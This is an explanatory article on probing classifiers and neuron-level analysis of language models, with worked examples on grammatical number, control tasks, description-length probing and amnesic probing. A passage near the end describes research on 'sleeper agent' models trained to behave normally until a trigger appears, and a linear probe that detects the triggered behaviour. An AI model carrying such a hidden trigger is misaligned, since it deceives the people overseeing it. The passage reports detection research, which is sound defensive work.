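# Neuron-level analysis and probing classifiers: what each shows about how language models acquire knowledge

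## Knowledge, neurons and four questions about them

Probing classifiers and neuron-level analysis are two ways of studying what a language model has learned. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the numbers a language model computes internally. Neuron-level analysis examines the language model's own units, singly or in groups, to find which inputs activate them, how removing them changes the output, and how they change during training.

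Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probes to work from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers were examining hidden units directly before then, and Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes the tradeoff between the two methods. A probe is a second model trained on the first model's representations. Direct examination needs no second model and identifies units that a researcher can then remove, but a single neuron may combine several unrelated meanings. Studies using each method have led researchers to claim that a model "knows" something, but they often mean different things by it.

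### Learning by prediction

A language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. The constants in this computation, called weights, are set by training. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the network predicts parts of a large body of text. Models such as Pythia and Llama predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The keys to the cabinet", such a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats these steps on more text.

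BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a variant of this task. Its trainers hid some words in a passage, and the network predicted them from the words on both sides, as in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies".

Neither task labels words as nouns or statements as true. But "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" much more often than "is" does, so a network gets a lower loss if it keeps track of the subject's number until the verb. It also gets a lower loss if it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

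One round of adjustment is a training step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one step. Pythia, a family of open models built for research, comes with checkpoints from a run of 143,000 steps. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compared 19 of them in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, with the step number roughly doubling from each to the next. Outside researchers can't make this kind of comparison for a model whose developers publish only the final weights.

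### The path of a token

BERT, Pythia and Llama are all transformers. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, follow a token step by step through Pythia-70m, a small model with six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. First the model looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one list of 512 numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. That list, or vector, is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result back into it. If r is the stream at one position, a the output of the attention part of a layer and m the output of its MLP block, then

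r(after the layer) = r(before the layer) + a + m

Only attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. (In BERT, a position can also read from later ones.) In the example sentence about the keys, from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts the verb from the stream at "cabinet", so attention has to move the information that "keys" is plural three positions to the right.

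The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. In Pythia-1B, the model that Yao and colleagues studied most closely, the incoming vector has 2,048 numbers and each of the 16 layers has 8,192 hidden units.

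After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It does this at every position, including the early ones whose predictions users don't see.

### Three things called a neuron

This example follows "keys" through one layer of a toy transformer whose stream has two numbers and whose MLP block has three hidden units. The MLP block works on the result of attention, as in many transformers, whereas in Pythia the two run in parallel.

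| Stage | Numbers at "keys" |
|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | 1, −1 |
| Stream once attention has added (1, 0) | 2, −1 |
| Hidden units of the MLP block | 1, 0, 2 |
| Output of the MLP block | 1, 3 |
| Stream after the layer | 3, 2 |

The first hidden unit adds the two incoming numbers, which gives 1. The second reverses the sign of the first number, which gives −2, and the nonlinear function turns negative values into 0. The third multiplies the second number by −2, which gives 2. Each hidden unit then adds its own fixed pair of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the output. Here the first unit adds (0, 1) and the third adds twice (0.5, 1), for a total of (1, 3).

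In the narrowest usage, a neuron is a hidden unit of the MLP block, so this layer has three neurons, with activations 1, 0 and 2. Wilam uses the word this way, as does the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). In the survey, a neuron fires when its activation is positive, so the first and third fire on "keys". Wilam studies the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 24 layers of 6,144 hidden units, or 147,456 neurons.

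Other researchers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector. In this sense, the toy layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 2. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studies neurons of this kind, and the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) extends the term to any single output dimension of any component. By the survey's count, a layer of the base version of BERT has 768 neurons, and one attention head has 64.

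The remaining use of "neuron" comes from work on recurrent networks, which came before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. Suppose a two-unit network receives the same vector (1, −1) for "keys" and has the state (0, 1) from "The". If the first unit doubles the first input and adds its own old value, and the second unit doubles its old value and adds the second input, the new state is (2, 1). Those two numbers are the activations of the network's two neurons. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network of this kind, with two layers of 650 units, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Its units also have gates, extra learned values that control how much of the old state is kept at each word.

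The differences matter for ablation, which means setting chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and observing how the output changes. Ablating the third hidden unit of the toy layer cuts the MLP output to (0, 1) and leaves (2, 0) in the stream. Ablating the first coordinate of the layer's output leaves (0, 2) and removes everything the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP block had written there. The hidden units are also arguably more natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, while the stream's coordinates could be changed, with matching changes to the surrounding weights, without affecting the model's behaviour. The choice of units strongly affects how many neurons a behaviour seems to need, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found for subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

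### Regularities and facts

Researchers have looked for two kinds of knowledge in language models, linguistic regularities and facts. Regularities, such as parts of speech or subject-verb agreement, hold across thousands of words. Facts concern particular things, so a model cannot infer that Paris is the capital of France from what it learns about Germany or Japan. An experimenter can therefore test a regularity on hundreds of sentences with different nouns, but has to test each fact separately, preferably in several wordings. Models may also learn the two differently. Belinkov cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that models need less text to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge.

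The border between rules and particulars is not sharp. English forms "goes" from "go" by a spelling rule, but in Pythia's vocabulary the two words are tokens 4566 and 564, and nothing in those numbers connects them. "Uphold" is a single token, while "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that for hundreds of common verbs the model has to memorise which singular and plural forms belong together, much as English speakers memorise "is" and "are". So even agreement, the standard example of a rule, depends partly on memorised word pairs.

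### Four questions, one example

A statement that a model "knows" something may answer any of these questions:

- Is the information decodable? That is, can a probe recover it from the model's representations, the vectors that a layer produces for a word or a sentence?
- In which units does it lie?
- Does the model use it, in the sense that the model's own output depends on it?
- How did training build it?

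The grammatical number of a subject is the best-studied case, and it shows how little an answer to one question settles the others.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT and could decode a noun's number almost perfectly from its vector in every layer. They then erased number from the vectors by removing the direction a probe relied on, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this until no linear probe could recover number. Erasing number from the subject noun made BERT less accurate at choosing the verb form, but only in the first eight layers. After layer 8, the noun's number was still just as decodable, but erasing it did no harm because the information had already passed to other positions in the sentence. A probe's accuracy on the noun therefore doesn't show whether BERT still uses the noun's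 vector to choose the verb.

Decoding also doesn't show where in a vector the information lies. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units of their recurrent network in turn and tested it on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Two units stood out. Ablating unit 776 cut accuracy from 92% to 48% on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and ablating unit 988 cut it from 87% to 54% on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Yet a linear classifier trained on all the other units still recovered the subject's number for several words, until the second noun appeared and the classifier gave that noun's number instead. In short sentences with nothing between subject and verb, no single ablation noticeably reduced accuracy. Where this network stores number depends on how far the verb is from its subject.

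To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on the model. Besides ablation, they use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) illustrate patching in *PatchLens* with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researchers rerun the Colosseum prompt with one vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers.

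Yao and colleagues measured the effect of both kinds of intervention using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, this log ratio averages 3.48 on sentences like the one about the keys. Setting 18 hidden units and one attention head to their average activations lowered it to 0.76, a 78% drop. Patching in their activations from the same sentence with the opposite subject number lowered it to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have lowered it to −3.48, so the patch produced 83% of that change.

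Interventions can also mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a learned feature in Pythia-70m (a direction that a second network had extracted from the activations) that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it high. They then ran the model without intervention on sentences such as "The dogs that the cat sees", where the next verb has to agree with "dogs". The feature's value instead depended on whether the nearer noun, "cat", was singular or plural. The model therefore does not use the feature for this kind of agreement, even though changing the feature can change the verb. A test of whether a model uses a unit also has to check the values the unit takes without intervention.

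Studying how a finished model does something reveals little about how it learned to do it. Pythia-1B had learned subject-verb agreement by about step 2,000, with 99% accuracy, and finished training at 95%. Yao and colleagues found that the mechanism changed over the same period. Two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The number of hidden units at the subject needed for half of the effect was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, and mostly the same units recurred. Someone who studied only the final weights would find the layer 13 head and have no reason to suspect the earlier mechanism.

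The method also affects when a model appears to learn something. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that a probe for the number of the upcoming verb improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own choice of verb improved fastest around step 1,400. Some of that gap may arise because the probe and the model were tested on different sentences. The last word before the verb is also a strong cue. A baseline using only that word scores 85% on the probe's task, and the probe rose to 93% only after roughly 1,000 steps.

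## How a probing classifier works and what its score measures

In the notation of Belinkov, f is the language model, and its layer l turns an input x, such as a sentence, into the vectors f_l(x). The probe g takes one of these vectors and predicts a property z. To test for parts of speech, for example, a researcher would:

1. freeze f, so that nothing in the experiment changes its weights;
2. run f on sentences that linguists have already tagged, and store the layer-l vector of each word with its tag;
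3. train g on most of these sentences to predict the tag from the vector;
4. count how often g predicts the right tag on the remaining sentences.

The simplest g is a linear probe. It computes Wh + b for a vector h, giving one score per tag, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. With vectors of 1,024 numbers and 45 tags, W has about 46,000 weights. A multilayer probe adds one or more layers of hidden units between the vector and the scores, like the MLP block of a transformer, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot.

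The accuracy in step 4 depends on the probe, the tagged sentences, the model f and the text f learned from. Belinkov asks whether a figure such as 87.8% is high or low. Researchers usually get a lower reference point by guessing the most common tag every time or by probing simpler representations, and an upper one from human annotators or from a model they train directly on the tagging task.

### Early probing studies

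In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) applied this design to vectors that represent whole sentences. They trained classifiers on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to predict a sentence's length (in eight bands), whether a given word occurs in it, and which of two words comes first. Using vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input, the classifiers predicted length with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% from always guessing the most common band. Even a plain average of the sentence's word vectors gave 45% to 65%.

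Adi and colleagues found that a classifier could predict a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors, even though averaging doesn't count words. The classifier used the magnitude of the averaged vector, which shrinks as a side effect of averaging more words. Word vectors scatter roughly around zero, so they cancel out more when more of them are averaged. If they were independent, the average of 20 would have about half the magnitude of the average of 5. Replacing every word with a random one reduced accuracy only slightly, so particular words were not giving the length away. Averaged vectors also gave 70% accuracy on word order, against 50% by chance, although reordering words doesn't change their average. Some words tend to come before others in English, and a classifier can learn this from its training examples.

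The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers at many locations. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Training directly pushes only the network's last layer to make the categories linearly separable.

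Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to choose between two hypotheses about how a network does arithmetic. They trained small recurrent networks, with 15 hidden units, to work out spelled-out sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". A network reading this from left to right could work out the inner bracket separately, so that after "three" it would hold 8, with 10 stored. Or it could keep a running total, which would be 2 at the same point. The two strategies predict different contents for the hidden state at each step, and the researchers tested for these with probes they called diagnostic classifiers. The results fitted a running total. This is a stronger design than testing whether some property is present, because the results could have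 supported the other hypothesis.

### Untrained networks also score well

Probes often score well on models that have learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that a model has learned something. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after the layers, whose weights were still random.

A probe can score almost as high on an untrained language network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the first recurrent layer and 96.6% on the second. When they fed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, the same kind of probe scored 96.3%. An untrained network mixes information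 from neighbouring words into each vector but preserves the word's identity. Since most English words have one usual part of speech, the probe can learn from its tagged sentences that "table", for example, is nearly always a noun.

This baseline keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only what comes after them, so comparing a trained network with it measures what training added to the recurrent layers. The gain in accuracy is less than one percentage point. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained networks clearly outperformed random ones only when the probe had much less training data, which suggests that a large probing dataset can hide a real difference.

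### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure how much a probe could learn on its own. It uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence, and "ran" a plural noun. These labels follow no grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its label. Even a probe that memorised every label could only guess the tags of words missing from the training sentences.

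Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the first recurrent layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

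The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the multilayer probe has over a million weights and learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, and its 71% accuracy on them was far above chance.

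Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Probing accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first recurrent layer than on the second, and several earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the linear probe's selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words from it more easily, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this explains the higher accuracy. Selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, so it distinguishes that network from the trained layers much better than accuracy does.

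Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes a great deal of memorising. They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, whereas the annotators treat it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining cues that ELMo itself keeps apart. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less misleading than the smaller one. The disagreement is about what probes are for. The more accurate probe is better for finding everything that the vectors contain,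 while the restrained one is better for learning how they are arranged.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a prompt, so that the language model itself produces the tag. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Control tasks rest on the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representations, so any success on them is due to the probe. That assumption is doubtful when the probe is mostly the pretrained model.

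Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's recipe to part-of-speech tagging almost unchanged. Belinkov notes that it is less clear what to randomise for sentence-level properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the vector's position. One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among vectors at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for Llama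 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures are in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

### The sentence already contains the answer

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They start by making "how much information" precise. Let T be a word's tag and R its vector. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the tag without seeing anything, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed after seeing the vector. The mutual information is the difference:

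I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A probe's average loss in bits is never lower than H(T | R), which nobody can compute directly. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on I(T; R), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In English, H(T) is 3.61 bits and the best probe tested on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that "learns the task" and one that finds information.

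Then comes the awkward part. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about something else. If BERT computes R from a sentence S and from nothing else, then I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that BERT never gives two different words in context exactly the same vector. In that case one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so no information has gone missing either:

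I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does. The proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic and doesn't depend on anything BERT learned. It also holds for a network with random weights, provided that network also gives different inputs different vectors. So the presence of information in a representation cannot by itself show that training put it there.

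Their experiments are consistent with this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. On parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, and its advantage in English was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). In Basque, its probe did slightly worse than the fastText one. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so it can't contain less information about the part of speech than fastText's does, and the probe had failed to extract some of it. On dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word and need more context, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12%.

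Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test, because most words are not very ambiguous. The objection arguably matters less in practice for facts. A town's name determines its latitude, so the theorem applies there too, but a probe can hardly calculate the latitude of an unfamiliar town from its spelling. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that Llama 2 and Pythia linearly represent the latitude and longitude of places. If the probe is tested on places it was not trained on, most of that knowledge has to come from the language model.

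### How hard is the information to extract?

The usual reply is that probing measures how easily information can be extracted, not how much there is. Alain and Bengio had already made this point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of the image file's raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would quickly warn a person of the danger. Similarly, a network's layers can't add information about a sentence, but they can rearrange it so that a simple computation can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable reading of the probing literature, but complain that nobody had properly defined "ease of extraction".

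Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the tags for a list of word vectors. Alice has the vectors and their tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right tag probability p, a suitable code can transmit that tag in −log₂ p bits, so a better probe allows a shorter message. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

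In their online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first t₁ tags with no help from any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags. Both of them then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and so on until all n tags have gone through. The total length is

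L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(tags tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ tags, and the sum runs over the blocks after the first one.

Suppose there are 80 words and four possible tags, and Alice sends the tags in blocks that end at 10, 20, 40 and 80. To keep the sums easy, let the probe give every right tag in a block the same probability. Here are two sets of vectors, A and B, for the same words:

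| Tags sent | Probe has seen | A: probability, bits | B: probability, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.25, 20 | 0.25, 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 tags | 0.50, 10 | 0.25, 20 |
| 21–40 | 20 tags | 0.71, 10 | 0.50, 20 |
| 41–80 | 40 tags | 0.84, 10 | 0.71, 20 |
| Total | | 50 | 80 |

Sending all 80 tags without a probe would take 160 bits, so the probe on A compresses them by a factor of 3.2 and the probe on B by a factor of 2. With enough tagged words, both probes might well reach the same final accuracy, but their code lengths would still differ because the probe on A needs fewer examples to get there.

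Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and counts them toward the total code length. It prunes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units when predicting real parts of speech, and 272 and 260 when predicting Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The two codes gave similar results throughout, so needing few examples and needing a small probe seem to reflect the same property of the vectors.

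Accuracy is most clearly misleading on ELMo's bottom layer, the word vectors. A probe there scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, which would imply that the layer encodes random tags better than grammatical ones. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On this layer, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, while code length never did.

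Description length also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech dropped from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length, measured with an online code, grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, it nearly doubled, from 570 to 1,081 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits for parts of speech, so even random mixing of context made the tags easier to extract, and training made them easier still. This is probably the most useful kind of probing result for someone who wants to know what a model learned. The data-processing inequality implies that training cannot have created the information, but description length can measure how much easier training made it to extract.

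Code length still depends on the choice of probe and dataset, as Belinkov points out, and it cannot show whether the model uses what the probe finds. But it is more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the accuracy ranking of the first two recurrent layers reversed, from 97.48% for the first and 97.31% for the second to 97.38% and 97.48%.

Differences that small may be noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to work out how many examples a comparison needs. They take half the difference between two probes' scores in a pilot study as the tolerable error, and solve a standard statistical bound for the sample size. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and an error of 0.05, they get about 40,000 training examples. But they miscount the possible probes as 2³² × 4,097. A probe has 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values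 each, which allows (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ combinations, and the same bound then gives some 73 million examples. The 40,000 is better treated as a rule of thumb, though in their experiments, datasets of the recommended size were large enough to detect the difference more than 80% of the time.

### Low scores

Early studies drew firmer conclusions from a probe's failure than from its success. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector doesn't encode it, or at least not usefully. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information was missing.

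The theorem of Pimentel and colleagues undermines the stronger version of this, and the Basque result shows how it fails in practice. A probe can do badly because it had too few examples, because it was too simple, or because the researcher picked the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe an example of wrong labels from a transformer trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. A linear probe on the fourth layer reached 99% when it labeled stones "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes that labeled them black or white scored only 62% to 75%, which had suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly or hardly at all.

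The model did represent the board, but it encoded whether each stone was "mine" rather than the stone's colour. Colour follows from whether a stone is "mine" and whose turn it is, and changing either one flips it. A weighted sum can't combine two yes-or-no facts in that way, so a linear probe for colour was bound to perform poorly.

A linear probe can also miss information because of how the model arranges it. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that represent a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, where no flat boundary can separate an inner layer from the one around it. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe limited to simple products of two words' vectors scored 89.0% at predicting which word each word depends on, while a multilayer probe scored 92.3%. The simpler probe apparently missed some information about sentence structure, but the multilayer probe also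 scored 93.0% on a control version of the task, so part of its advantage may come from what the probe itself learned. A low score shows that this kind of probe, with these labels and this much data, did not find the property in this layer.

### What a linear probe establishes

In a review, Belinkov found that researchers had been using words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. He recommended replacing absolute claims about how good a representation is with relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted from it, supported by controls. He also warned that models usually differ in training text as well as design, so a gap between their probing scores may not come from the architecture.

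Recent surveys have largely adopted this position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the result of a successful probe as decodability, which they call coarse, correlational evidence. They consider probes appropriate for comparing layers, checking for sensitive information and generating hypotheses, but not for concluding from low accuracy that a property isn't encoded, or for claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone. Their standards for a probing study include control-task baselines, the simplest adequate probe, results for all layers instead of only the best one, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits.

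They also count "establishing information presence" among the appropriate uses, but given the data-processing inequality, presence is close to guaranteed before the experiment starts. A linear probe can further show that the information is linearly accessible in a given layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's coordinates is enough to recover it.

Lee and colleagues are stricter about generalizing such a result. They consider a claim that a model represents something linearly to be well defined only for a specific model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. They counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, and found that many of those they examined assumed the hypothesis to justify linear probes and similar tools. The theoretical arguments they review for the hypothesis cover only the last layer, but much probing work studies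 the middle layers.

For some purposes, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. To build the probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the model's activations over prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. Projecting new activations onto this single direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the task was easy because triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated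 them. The probe worked very well as a detector, but its success reveals little about how the model stores its instructions.

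## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can detect sleeper agents whether or not the model itself relies on the direction that the probe measures. Explaining the model's behaviour with a probe is harder, because the probe's score does not depend on what the model predicts. Belinkov points out that the model's original task plays no further part in the experiment once researchers have stored the frozen model's vectors. The model's later layers process the same vectors with their own weights, which may respond to quite different directions.

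### Control datasets

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that did not help the model in training. Their task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs, out of about 393,000, in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every example, so it cannot help the network choose among the three answers. They trained one network on this control dataset and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense on sentences that vary in tense.

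The scores were almost identical. When a recurrent network that averages its hidden states was trained on the control dataset, the probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on ordinary pairs. Chance was 50%. The scores were also close for control datasets with only singular subjects (78.8%, against 79.5% for ordinary pairs) or only singular objects (75.5% against 76.1%).

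Most of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, and again hardly differed between the control dataset and ordinary pairs. It would therefore have been a mistake to credit the inference task with teaching the network about tense.

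A probe can detect random noise that is irrelevant to a network's task. In one artificial task, a network had to classify whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe predicted whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need for the task.

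The experiments show that a probe for tense would score about as well on a language model even if the model ignored tense. Whether language models do ignore it is a separate question, because the networks tested were small and had a narrow task, while predicting text gives a language model some reason to track almost any property of language.

### Removing what the probe found

An obvious test is to delete the property from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for this called iterative null-space projection (INLP), originally to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender. A linear probe for a two-way property depends on a vector x only through the product wᵀx, where w is the probe's weight vector. Subtracting the part of x that lies along w makes that product zero:

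Px = x − w (wᵀx) / (wᵀw)

With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the product is 10 and wᵀw is 25, so the projection subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gives every vector the same score. For a property with several values, the probe has a matrix W with one row per value, and the projection becomes

P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when some rows are redundant. The result lies in the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero.

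One round of projection is rarely enough to remove a property, because other directions also correlate with it. The researcher repeats the cycle on the projected vectors, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number, until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can extract, and a transformer's MLP blocks can also extract nonlinear information.

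### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to BERT-base. They removed one linguistic property at a time from the last layer's vectors, passed the result to the part of BERT that scores words, and measured how often the model still picked the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word itself, so the unmodified model was right 94% of the time.

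Any damage to a vector can hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a further check, they restored the deleted label as 32 extra numbers and retrained the word-scoring step. If accuracy recovered, the missing label could explain the earlier drop.

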